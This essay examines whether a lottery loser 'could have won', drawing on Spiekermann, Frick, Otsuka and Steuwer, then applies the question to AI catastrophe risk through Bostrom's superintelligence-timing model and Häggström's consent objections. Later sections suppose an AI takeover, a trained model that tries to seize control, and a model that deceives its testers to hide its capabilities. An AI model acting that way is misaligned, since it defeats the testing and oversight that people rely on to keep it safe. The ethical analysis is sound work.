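When the doctor says that Bob had a fair chance, his sister may take this to mean that he could have won. Spiekermann thinks the doctor owes her the statement that Bob could have won, and that it has to be true. On this proposal, whoever runs a lottery should be able to tell the loser that the odds were fair, that the result could easily have gone the other way, and that the loser would then have won. If several lotteries have equally fair odds, the doctor should choose the one that makes these claims most plausible, whoever loses.

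"Easily" refers to how small a change would have let the loser win, not to how likely she was to win. Someone who loses at odds of ten million to one could easily have won in this sense if a slightly different bounce would have brought out her ball. Bob could also easily have won a draw in which he held one ticket and Ann held nine, so the doctor has to mention the odds as well.

### Four ways to choose between Ann and Bob

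Spiekermann compares four lotteries. Applied to Ann and Bob, they work like this:

- **Coin toss:** Ann gets the kidney if the coin lands heads, and Bob gets it if the coin lands tails.
- **Symmetric conception:** The doctor knows that one patient's date of conception was an even day of the month and the other's was odd, but not which was which. A test reveals the dates, and the patient with the even date gets the kidney.
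- **Asymmetric conception:** Bob gets the kidney if his date of conception was even, and otherwise Ann gets it. Her own date makes no difference.
- **Old university number:** Dutch universities used to allocate places on some oversubscribed courses by lot. Suppose Ann and Bob each drew a random number in such a lottery decades ago and have long forgotten it. The doctor looks up the numbers and gives the kidney to the patient with the lower one.

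In all four lotteries, each patient has a one in two chance, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. If a lottery only has to keep out bad reasons, any of the four will do, because nobody knows whom it favours. Elster thought it made no difference how early the random step came, since one random event anywhere in the chain makes the final result random. Spiekermann accepts the mathematics but thinks every lottery except the coin toss can leave a loser with a poor explanation.

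Suppose Bob loses the symmetric conception lottery. He could have won only if his parents had conceived a child on a different day, almost certainly from a different sperm. That child would have had different genes, and Spiekermann assumes it would not have been Bob. So Bob could not have won, though somebody else might have been born in his place and won.

In the asymmetric version, this problem affects only Bob. If Ann loses, the doctor can tell her that she would have won if a stranger's parents had conceived on a different day. The doctor therefore has a good explanation for Ann but not for Bob, although their claims are equal.

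The old university number raises a different problem. Bob would have had the same genes whatever number he drew, but a lower number might have sent him to Amsterdam instead of Groningen. There he would have had different friends and partners, and by fifty he might have been a very different man. But if he had won a coin toss, he would have had the same plans and values he has now.

Spiekermann draws four conditions from these cases. Identity preservation requires that the loser, not someone else, could have won. Easy reversal requires that a small change would have been enough for the loser to win. Psychological similarity requires that the loser would have been much the same person after winning. Symmetry requires that the explanation would be equally good for either possible loser.

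| | Identity preservation | Easy reversal | Psychological similarity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric conception | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric conception | Only for Ann | Yes | Only for Ann | No |
| Old university number | Yes | Yes | Only weakly | Yes |

Of these, Spiekermann calls only the asymmetric lottery unfair. The symmetric conception lottery and the old university number treat the patients alike, but they give the loser only a weak reason to accept the result.

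Bob might say he can easily imagine winning with his old number, because the doctor could have favoured the higher number. Spiekermann replies that this would have been a different lottery, and that we can't defend a procedure by pointing out that another rule, or a clerical error, would have helped the loser. Bob might also imagine drawing a lower number and still turning out the same, but that would take what the philosopher David Lewis called a small miracle, such as a character that stays the same whatever university Bob attends and whomever he meets there.

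The doctor could repair the old university lottery just by tossing a coin to decide whether the higher or the lower number wins. Spiekermann accepts that an extra random step like this amounts to a new lottery, so Bob could now easily have won. Yet nobody's odds have changed, and nobody knows any more about who will win. If the extra toss seems pointless, then whether Bob could easily have won can't matter very much.

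Spiekermann thinks a real chance of winning matters partly because it shows respect. He imagines a man telling his former partner, a political activist, that they would have been a great couple without her politics. The remark is disrespectful because she wouldn't be who she is without them. He thinks it is similarly disrespectful to tell Bob he would have won if he had been someone else. But the man is finding fault with his former partner, while a doctor who looks up an old number isn't criticising Bob for having studied in Groningen.

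The other reason to prefer the coin is to spare the loser from learning that he had already lost while he was still hoping to win. If the lottery uses a number in an old file, Bob may spend a week hoping for a kidney after that number has ruled him out. This seems a better reason than the first, at least if Bob knows about the lottery far enough in advance to get his hopes up.

### Scratch cards and genes

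The proposal matters most for the hidden-gene vaccine, which fails 1,000 children because of a gene that nobody can identify in time. Spiekermann changes the vaccine cases so that the children whom the vaccine fails survive with a disability and constant pain. Leo, one of these children, can then ask the officials why they took the risk. If the vaccine had failed at random, they could truthfully tell him that he might easily have been well, but they can't say this about the hidden-gene vaccine, because it was always going to fail him.

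Frick denies that it matters whether the loser could really have won. Suppose Bob has a ticket for a draw that a truly random machine will make tomorrow, with a one in two chance of £100. Someone offers to swap it for a scratch card with the same odds and prize, plus £1 in cash. The card is already a winner or a loser, but nobody knows which. The expected value is £50 for the ticket and £51 for the card with the cash. Frick sees no good reason to refuse the swap. He adds that losing is no worse for Bob if the result was already fixed than if it could have gone either way.

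Spiekermann replies that people often care how a result comes about, and that this need not be irrational. It is unclear whether they prefer a genuinely random process when they could suffer a major loss. They may, but the reply only applies to people who have that preference, and Leo may just have wanted to be healthy.

Spiekermann also points out that someone who loses on a scratch card could easily have won if he or the shop assistant had picked a different card, but Leo could not have picked different genes. This is a better reply, but it makes objective chance less important than it first seemed. Once Bob is holding the card, anyone could learn the result by scratching it, so his objective chance of winning is already 1 or 0. If he could still easily have won, that is because a small accident gave him this card a moment ago.

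Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a cylinder that somebody has already spun. If the shooter now aims at Ann and pulls the trigger, she is already certain to die or certain to live, assuming the gun works. Steuwer, who measures complaints by objective chance, would have to treat her as certain to die if the bullet is in line with the barrel. By Spiekermann's four conditions, she could easily have escaped, because a slightly harder spin would have saved her. Her complaint seems to be the same whether the cylinder is spun just before or just after the shooter aims, which counts in favour of Spiekermann's version.

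His claim about Leo is less secure, because it assumes that a child with different genes would have been a different child. That is plausible if the parents conceive on another day, since much of the child's genetic makeup would differ. But the hidden gene might affect only how a child responds to this vaccine. People with an inherited illness often say they could have been born without it, and they don't usually mean that someone else could have been born instead. If they are right, Leo could have been born without the gene and had the same personality. His complaint would then be that his fate was already certain when the officials chose.

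Officials could sometimes remove this complaint without harming any more children. Suppose they have 1,000 versions of the vaccine, each of which would fail a different thousand of the million children. If they pick a version by a fair draw, Leo has a real 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping harm, and they can tell him so. The draw would be worth holding, if only because it stops anyone from choosing a version to protect their own child.

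### The wheel in the sky

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, compares the roulette wheel that will kill one of 40 million Californians with the case of the man's leg in Florida. Spiekermann reports that Otsuka also compares the wheel with a measure that would paralyse all four limbs of one Californian, who has a certain genetic makeup but whose identity nobody knows. Either the wheel or this measure would save many people in the Midwest. Otsuka thinks spinning the wheel is harder to justify. He agrees that only the wheel distributes objective chances equally, but thinks this "should not count for that much".

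Death is worse than this paralysis. Suppose death is a loss of 100 and the paralysis a loss of 60. On the evidence people have, each Californian's expected loss is 100 ÷ 40 million with the wheel and 60 ÷ 40 million with the measure that causes paralysis. Everyone should therefore prefer the second measure, and its victim will also lose less than the wheel's victim would. The main argument for the wheel is that the person it kills could have escaped.

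Spiekermann thinks this might decide the case but doesn't insist on it. Steuwer's view seems to require spinning the wheel, because the Californian with the genetic makeup has a full complaint against being paralysed, while nobody can complain of more than a 1 in 40 million chance of being killed by the wheel. Otsuka's answer is easier to accept. It would be strange to let someone die rather than let someone else be paralysed, just because no particular person was certain to die.

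Steuwer has better support in a case where the harms are equal. Instead of a wheel, the government could release a dust cloud that will kill one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition. Otsuka would sacrifice the man's leg in both cases. Steuwer would do so only in the dust case, because the dust's victim is already certain to die.

Steuwer also mentions a story, since debunked, that Churchill knew German bombers were about to attack Coventry and did nothing in order to protect secret intelligence. People saw this as a grave accusation, even though the sacrifice was supposed to reduce deaths in the war overall. Steuwer suggests that they objected to dooming the people of Coventry rather than exposing people elsewhere to a risk. But they may have objected to a leader abandoning people he could have protected, in which case a leader who picked the city by lot might have shocked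 them just as much.

### If every result is fixed in advance

According to determinism, the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. If this is true of coins, Bob had already lost before the doctor tossed one. He and Leo would then both have been certain to lose.

Seamus Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, sets out the argument. (This is not the Bradley who writes with Stefánsson.) Suppose Bob's objective chance of winning is one half:

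1. If so, it is possible for him to win and possible for him to lose.
2. There are therefore two possible worlds with the same laws and the same facts before the toss, and he wins in only one of them.
3. But if determinism is true, worlds that share their laws and all the facts at one time never differ later.

If determinism is true, Bob's chance must have been 0 or 1 all along, not one half. Frick accepts this conclusion, which is one reason he sees nothing special about the doomed children.

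Spiekermann replies that objective chance can still exist at the level of what any human being could predict. Nobody could ever measure the throw, the air currents and the floor precisely enough to predict how a bouncing coin will land, whereas a test could reveal Leo's gene if there were time. Spiekermann therefore thinks "you could have won" is true of Bob and false of Leo, even in a deterministic world.

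In Steuwer's example of how sensitive a coin might be, a toss with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons lands heads, one between 0.18349 and 0.18352 lands tails, and so on in alternating bands about 0.00004 newtons wide. If the doctor's tosses vary over a range of 0.02 newtons, they cover about 500 bands, half of them heads. Any reasonably smooth spread of forces over that range will give heads about half the time. Seamus Bradley traces this way of finding chances in a deterministic system to the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

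Steuwer thinks the relevant level is the one at which people act. A doctor can choose to toss a coin but can't choose to toss it with exactly 0.18346 newtons of force. Even a complete history of people and coins would not determine how the next toss will land, though a complete history of every particle might. Steuwer thinks road accidents are random in the same way, but a fatal allergic reaction to a vaccine may not be.

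In ordinary use, whether something "could" happen depends on which facts we hold fixed. In Seamus Bradley's example, someone who has never learned Finnish can speak it in the sense of having the vocal cords for it, but can't in the sense of knowing the language. Emery's *Chance and Determinism* describes a version of the link between chance and possibility that holds fixed the laws and the large-scale history of the world, but not the position of every particle. On this version Bob could have won, because the room could have looked the same before the toss, with a few molecules in different places, and the coin could have landed the other way.

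### Whether such chances are real

Critics doubt that these are real chances. Lewis called them "counterfeit", and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer regards them as epistemic. If the position of every particle already settled that Bob would lose, a probability of one half seems to measure only our ignorance.

Steuwer answers that scientists use such probabilities to explain things. Ice melts in warm water because it is overwhelmingly likely to, and our "ignorance cannot explain" why it melts. Emery makes a similar argument about gas in a box. The laws allow all the gas to gather in one half, but this is so unlikely that nobody ever sees it. Schaffer would explain the same behaviour by the exact starting position of every particle. Emery thinks we should accept the probabilistic explanation by default, because scientists have long used it.

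Another problem is that Spiekermann defines objective chance in terms of the best evidence people could have. Emery calls a probability objective only if it doesn't depend on our evidence or on what kind of creatures we are. By that standard, a chance that exists because humans can't measure finely enough may not be objective.

Suppose engineers build a camera that can predict the result of a coin toss while the coin is in the air, provided someone catches the coin. Spiekermann could reply that no camera can do this for a coin that bounces. But then Bob would have a better reason to accept a loss if the doctor let the coin bounce than if the doctor caught it, even if nobody was using the camera. He would have a better reason still if the doctor used a quantum device, which Spiekermann recommends where one is available. Even a quantum device might not be enough, because in Bohmian mechanics,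 a version of quantum theory with deterministic laws, the initial state fixes the result. It is hard to believe that Bob's complaint depends on which version of quantum theory is correct.

Seamus Bradley suspects that the dispute may be partly about words. Critics who accept only chances at the lowest level of description have to show that such a level exists. Bob's sister doesn't need to settle this, because she wants to know whether someone had arranged for Bob to lose, or could have found out that he would, and the doctor can answer that without mentioning particles.

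### Fair draws without open results

Otsuka (2017), in *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, accepts that a coin's objective chance of landing heads is almost certainly 0 or 1, and that it seems to be one half only because we are ignorant. He still thinks the toss makes things fairer, because Ann and Bob receive equal amounts of something it is rational for them to value equally, since their evidence gives both the same reason to hope. He defended this view again in the 2023 talk on determinism. According to Steuwer, Otsuka also thinks a truly random lottery would be fairer still, if anyone could run one.

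Spiekermann argues that people who deny that there are chances in a deterministic world have trouble explaining why we should hold lotteries. Although they can't say that the toss gives Bob an objective chance between 0 and 1, they can answer that it gives him as good a prospect as Ann's on all the evidence anyone has.

The view implies that losing information can make things fairer, an odd consequence that Otsuka accepts. Suppose a sealed file would reveal which of two patients is going to live, but a fire destroys it before anyone reads it. The patients' prospects are now equal as far as anyone can tell, so the fire has made things fairer without changing who will live.

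Otsuka argues that it would be self-defeating for the doctor to burn such files on purpose, because the value of a prospect depends on the best available evidence, and destroying that evidence is not a way of assessing it. This explains why officials may not erase the names of the doomed children to turn a known-gene vaccine into a hidden-gene one. It explains less clearly why an accidental fire should make things fairer. Perhaps the fire only leaves the doctor without better evidence, so that treating the patients equally is the best the doctor can do.

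On Otsuka's account, the doctor can tell Bob's sister that nobody had more reason to expect Ann to win than to expect Bob to win. This is true whether the doctor used a coin in the air, a coin under a cup or an old university number, even if determinism is true. But it is false if the doctor had evidence about who would win and hid it.

### A reason or a consolation

"You could have won" doesn't justify a loss by itself, just as a careless driver can't defend himself by saying that his victim nearly escaped. When a doctor tosses a coin for a kidney and Bob loses, the shortage of kidneys, the equal claims and the fair odds mainly justify the result. Bob could also have won, meaning that nothing had settled the matter against him before the doctor considered his claim. That is a further reason to accept the procedure, though not a benefit, and Bob's sister may want to hear it if she suspects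 that the result was never in doubt.

Having had a real chance is less reliable as a consolation. Spiekermann says that a lottery should reconcile losers to the result as far as possible, but a narrow loss can be harder to bear than a hopeless one. Someone who misses a prize by one digit may dwell on it for years and find it harder to forget than someone who never had a chance. If the doctor only wanted to comfort Bob's sister, the best thing to say would depend on her temperament, and it might not be true.

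Spiekermann claims only that a true "you could have won" counts in favour of a lottery when other things are equal. That seems right, since tossing a coin is as easy as looking up an old number. To test how much it counts, suppose the random vaccine fails 1,010 children on average and the hidden-gene vaccine fails exactly 1,000. With the random vaccine, officials could truthfully tell every victim that they might easily have escaped. But each child's risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.101%, so every parent would prefer the hidden-gene vaccine. Steuwer's view still seems to favour the random one, because none of its victims is doomed beforehand. Officials who followed that view would accept ten more victims, on average, so that they could give every victim a better explanation.

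## What victims of an AI catastrophe could be told

Advanced AI might put everyone on Earth in danger at once, and some of the people who build it think the danger is large. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In November, Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

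An AI takeover need not kill everyone. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems are pursuing goals and running things, and nobody can stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or even higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

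Suppose an AI catastrophe happens, and the only thing anyone can tell the victims is that they had a good chance of avoiding harm, the same as everyone else's. Philosophers have hardly applied the debate about lotteries to AI, so testing this reply means extending their arguments to a case they did not discuss, and they might not accept the results.

### Two ways to endanger eight billion people

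Two hypothetical catastrophes each give every one of the world's eight billion people a 10% risk of death. In the first, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of harming nobody. In the second, AI is certain to kill a random tenth of the population.

| | Everyone or no one | A random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
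| Chance that anyone dies | 10% | 100% |
| Deaths if AI kills anyone | 8 billion | 800 million |
| Survivors if AI kills anyone | None | 7.2 billion |

The first is a correlated risk, like Steuwer's gas. Everyone has the same chance of harm and the same outcome, as when a coin toss decided whether the hospital received two kidneys or none. No victim can point to someone who fared better, so none can complain of being treated worse than others. They can still complain that somebody put them in danger. Telling them "You had an equal chance" would be true, but it would not answer that complaint.

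The second catastrophe harms some people and spares others. A victim's family can ask why anyone had to die, and why it had to be this person and not a neighbour. The equal chance is a decent answer to the second question, because it would have been worse if the people in charge had steered the harm towards poor countries or anyone who had criticised them. But it doesn't answer the first, just as the thief's coin toss didn't justify robbing either stranger.

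The reply would also come at a different time in the two catastrophes. Bob's sister hears about his fair chance after he has lost. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to hear the reply, so anyone who wants to justify the risk has to do so beforehand, to people who might still be lucky. Telling them "You have a 90% chance" can reassure them then, but it isn't meant to console them for dying.

Most people would probably think the first catastrophe worse, because it could end humanity, whereas the second leaves 7.2 billion people alive. Yet an ex post contractualist who discounts a complaint by the chance that anyone dies would object ten times as strongly to the second. Someone who cares only about equal outcomes would also prefer the first, since its victims all fare alike. Both results suggest that extinction is bad mainly for reasons that have little to do with fairness between people,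 just as throwing the kidney away was bad even though it was perfectly fair to Ann and Bob.

A real catastrophe might fall in between. Christiano worries that people could die after a takeover because they could not keep their environment habitable. If so, survival might well depend on where people lived and what they owned, in which case it would be false to say everyone had the same chance.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

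In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be in our interest despite the risk of catastrophe. He compares it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you, rather than to playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless something changes. A superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

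Bostrom and people who compare AI to Russian roulette disagree about how we would fare without AI. Bostrom thinks we are like Bob, who would certainly die without his operation. The others think we are more like Carla, who was healthy until the hospital operated on her by mistake.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That gives an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

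(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Life expectancy would be higher than 40 years as long as the risk, x, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. With a 10% risk, it would be 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the cut-off is high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off would fall to 33%.

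The model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and later models in the paper make extra years count for less. But with the rate of decline in value that Bostrom takes from health economics, the simple model's cut-off only falls to about 93%.

More importantly, there is a third option, which is to wait. Safety research might reduce the risk in the meantime, although people would go on dying of other causes. In Bostrom's model, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If launching now carries a 10% risk, waiting a year raises life expectancy only if that year's research brings the risk down to about 7.8% or less. If the risk is 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is nearly nine years,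 and launching then would still carry a 32% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom warns that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. It also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, which nobody really can. The 97% is the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom doesn't claim that a risk is acceptable just because it is lower. His practical advice is to move quickly until the technology exists and then be ready to slow down before using it widely. Researchers could learn most about its dangers at that stage, because they would have the actual system to study.

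### What life expectancy leaves out

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that we could read the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the simple model assigns both catastrophes the same value, 1,260 years, because each gives every person a 90% chance of a very long life.

The model therefore also implies that it would be better to kill 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy beforehand would be 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40. Almost everybody would find this plan monstrous, even if the victims were chosen by a fair lottery. Hardly anyone would kill even one person in ten at random to give the other nine an extra thousand years.

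Killing people on purpose is different from developing a technology that might kill them, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But this means that a rise in everyone's life expectancy doesn't justify a policy by itself. We also have to know what the policy does to people to achieve it.

The paper appalled the mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper ignores what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was mad and would not even say 1%.

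Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom suggests that the effects of caring about others roughly cancel out, because grandparents would delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young would hurry it for their parents and grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only people who are already alive. For someone who cares about later generations, the first catastrophe is much worse than the second, even though their own odds are the same in both.

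Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed and then denying that it is a recommendation. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. This criticism is a little harsh, because Bostrom's earlier work concentrated on future generations and the paper's title mentions "existing people". Still, a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily forget how much it leaves out.

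The comparison also suits some people better than others. Bostrom says that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so people who face the same odds can have different amounts at stake. The disease may also be treatable by other means. Bostrom accepts that if doctors were about to slow ageing dramatically without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for a safer launch.

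### The driver who asks first

In an earlier paper, Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the taxi driver's jump with the decision by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to release GPT-5. The cases differ in that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver at least asks permission. Häggström thinks all three differences mean that Altman should have been even more careful than the driver. GPT-5 did not take over the world, but that doesn't show that releasing it was right, just as a safe landing wouldn't show that the driver was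 right to jump.

The taxi case is a small version of the first catastrophe. The driver and the passengers have the same odds and will live or die together. If the driver jumped without asking, he couldn't defend himself by saying that everyone in the car had an equal chance. His being in the car too might show that he sincerely thought the jump was safe, but people often take reckless risks that they sincerely think are safe.

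Bostrom could reply that the example has the wrong baseline. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the bridge, a 1% risk might be well worth taking. That seems right, at least for that passenger. But the driver should still ask the passengers first, just as a surgeon asks a patient before operating. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", even though its argument relies on a comparison with surgery.

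Consent is hard to define when a decision affects everyone. Häggström accepts that the medical rule can't simply carry over, because no large project would go ahead if every person on Earth could veto it. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that without a veto, individuals can't opt out, so we shouldn't call the result informed consent. Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In a reply to Bostrom, he suggested that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

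A vote would weaken some complaints more than others. Suppose 70% of adults voted to go ahead, knowing the risk, and everyone died. Those who voted yes could hardly have complained that somebody had endangered them without asking. Those who voted no could still have said that others forced the risk on them, and children would have had no vote. The dissenters did have an equal say, which is worth more than an equal chance because they could use it to argue and change people's minds. Democracies impose many risks on unwilling minorities in this way, but the losing side can usually try again at the next election, which would be impossible after an extinction.

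At present, investors get a clearer warning than most people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who reads this can avoid losing money by not buying the shares, but they still face the risk of catastrophe, along with billions of people who haven't read the warning. An employee who was leaving Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

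### A small risk taken many times

Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known puzzles, and we couldn't cross the street if we refused every risk of starting a global disaster. But there has to be some limit on how large a risk is acceptable.

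Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his might be as high as 2%. Separately, he estimates the actual risk at about 2%. Häggström interprets the parameter as a limit for AI development as a whole, meaning that Aaronson would not consider the danger reason enough to stop if the chance of extinction were below it. For eight billion people, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

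He also warns against using the limit for one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If every release adds a new and independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ:

| Number of releases | Chance of disaster by then |
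|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 87% |

To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each one could add no more than about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

The risks from different releases may not be independent. If the main uncertainty is whether a training method that all the companies use produces trustworthy systems, then a series of safe releases is some evidence that the next will be safe too, and the total risk is lower than in the table. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise.

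Repetition makes it easy to mislead people about their odds. Suppose the 35th release kills everyone. Before each release, the company responsible could truthfully have told the public that they had a 98% chance of surviving it. But someone alive before the first release had a less than even chance of surviving all 35. If a doctor had made Bob win five tosses in a row to get the kidney, it would be dishonest to tell his sister only the odds of the last one.

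### Whether the danger was already there

After a fair coin toss, Spiekermann's doctor can say that the loser could easily have won. Whether this would be true of people killed by AI depends on where the 10% comes from. Consider two possibilities:

- Training has produced a model that either will or won't try to seize control as soon as people start using it. Nobody can tell which, but the evidence makes it 10% likely that it will.
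- The model has a known weakness that will cause a disaster only if several unlucky things happen together, and the chance of that is 10%.

In the first case, the model is like the coin under the cup. The numbers inside the model that determine how it responds stop changing once training ends. If its dangerous tendencies lie in those numbers, the objective chance of disaster is already close to 1 or 0 before anyone releases the model, and the 10% only reflects people's uncertainty.

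Häggström's example of such odds is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but added that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so nobody was ever in danger of it. If the physics had been different, everyone would have been doomed from the moment the bomb went off, and it would have been false to say that they might easily have survived.

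AI is probably less clear-cut. What a finished model does also depends on who uses it, which tools they give it and whether somebody notices a problem in time to switch it off. A model with dangerous tendencies might never get an opportunity to act on them. Luck may also have played a part earlier, in training, since a slightly different run might have produced a safer model. If so, the victims could easily have escaped in Spiekermann's sense, as someone with a losing scratch card could easily have picked a different one.

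One of Bostrom's later models shows how much the odds can depend on knowledge. He supposes that a new system's true risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and that developers at first consider these equally likely. They can test the system, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk. Before any tests, the average risk is 50%. The average falls to about 20% if the system passes one test and to about 12% if it passes a second. These figures leave out any improvements that developers make between tests. The system is as dangerous as before, but the public's apparent chance of survival has risen from 50% to about 88%.

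Häggström doubts that developers can rely on such tests. No finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model capable of deceiving its testers might hide what it can do. If he is right, developers may have to decide while still largely ignorant.

Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, doubts that the numbers mean much at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of what two groups of friends would consider sane, about 50% and about 0.1%. (The geometric mean is the square root of their product, which comes to 2.2%.)

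If Gold is right, nobody can honestly promise the public a 90% chance. But if the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, we could still honestly say that everyone's chance is equal, because we would all live or die together, whatever the probability. Someone who wants to live, though, cares less about whether their chance is equal to other people's than about how high it is.

It is less obvious that hidden danger should change the decision itself. Steuwer measures complaints by objective chance, which seemed to rule out the hidden-gene vaccine because officials knew it would doom some children. AI developers don't know whether anyone is doomed. Everybody has a full complaint against releasing the finished model if it is dangerous, and nobody has any if it is safe. Developers have to decide based on how likely each possibility is, so they still need the 10%.

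Hidden danger does affect what developers should do first. If a finished model is already either safe or dangerous, testing might reveal which, and the public can ask why the company didn't look harder. Frick thinks officials may skip a test that is too expensive. But the expense of delaying a product for a few more months of testing looks small beside a 10% risk to eight billion people. If superintelligence would cure diseases, some people would also die because of the delay, though on Bostrom's figures a large enough drop in risk would outweigh those deaths.

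### What an honest developer could say

The best case for the reply combines Bostrom's figures with Frick's way of justifying the random vaccine. Suppose developers launch superintelligence only when waiting longer would do the average person more harm than good. Before the launch, they could tell anyone who asked: "You are going to die within a few decades. Launching superintelligence gives you a 90% chance of a far longer and healthier life. We and our children are taking the same risk. We aren't sacrificing you for anybody else."

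If all of this were true, it would be a serious justification. As with the random vaccine, someone who cared only about you and had the same evidence would choose the launch on your behalf. It would also answer the common objection that the people who make the decisions in dangerous industries live far from the fumes.

But the equality of the chances adds little to the justification. Suppose half the population faced a risk of 8% and the other half a risk of 12%. On Bostrom's figures, their life expectancies would be 1,288 and 1,232 years. The second group might ask why they had the worse odds, but their life expectancy would still be far above the 40 years they would otherwise have, and the justification would be almost as strong. If everyone instead faced the same 10% risk in exchange for slightly better software, the launch would be indefensible even though the chances were equal.

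The other claims in the developers' speech are also hard to make truthfully. Everyone may share the danger, but Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch could gain a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. A founder who stands to gain a fortune has more reason than most people to accept the risks. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence.

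Victims could also have a complaint even if the launch was better than never building superintelligence. Christiano says the risk over the next year is significantly more than 10% if developers race without precautions. Suppose it is 15% without precautions and 10% with them. Someone facing the 15% risk can complain about the extra five percentage points, even if both launches would raise their life expectancy. Bob could make the same complaint about the surgeon whose carelessness lowered his odds.

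Developers may answer that a pause would not have helped. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent. A company only slightly ahead of its rivals can add that if it had waited, somebody else would have launched an equally dangerous system a few months later. If that is true, its decision may have made little difference to anyone's chances.

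This might excuse a single company that had tried and failed to get the others to slow down, but it doesn't excuse the companies as a group. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a statement in which Christiano wrote that the AI industry as a whole, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If two drivers race through a town and one of them hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can complain about the race even though each driver can say that the other would not have slowed down.
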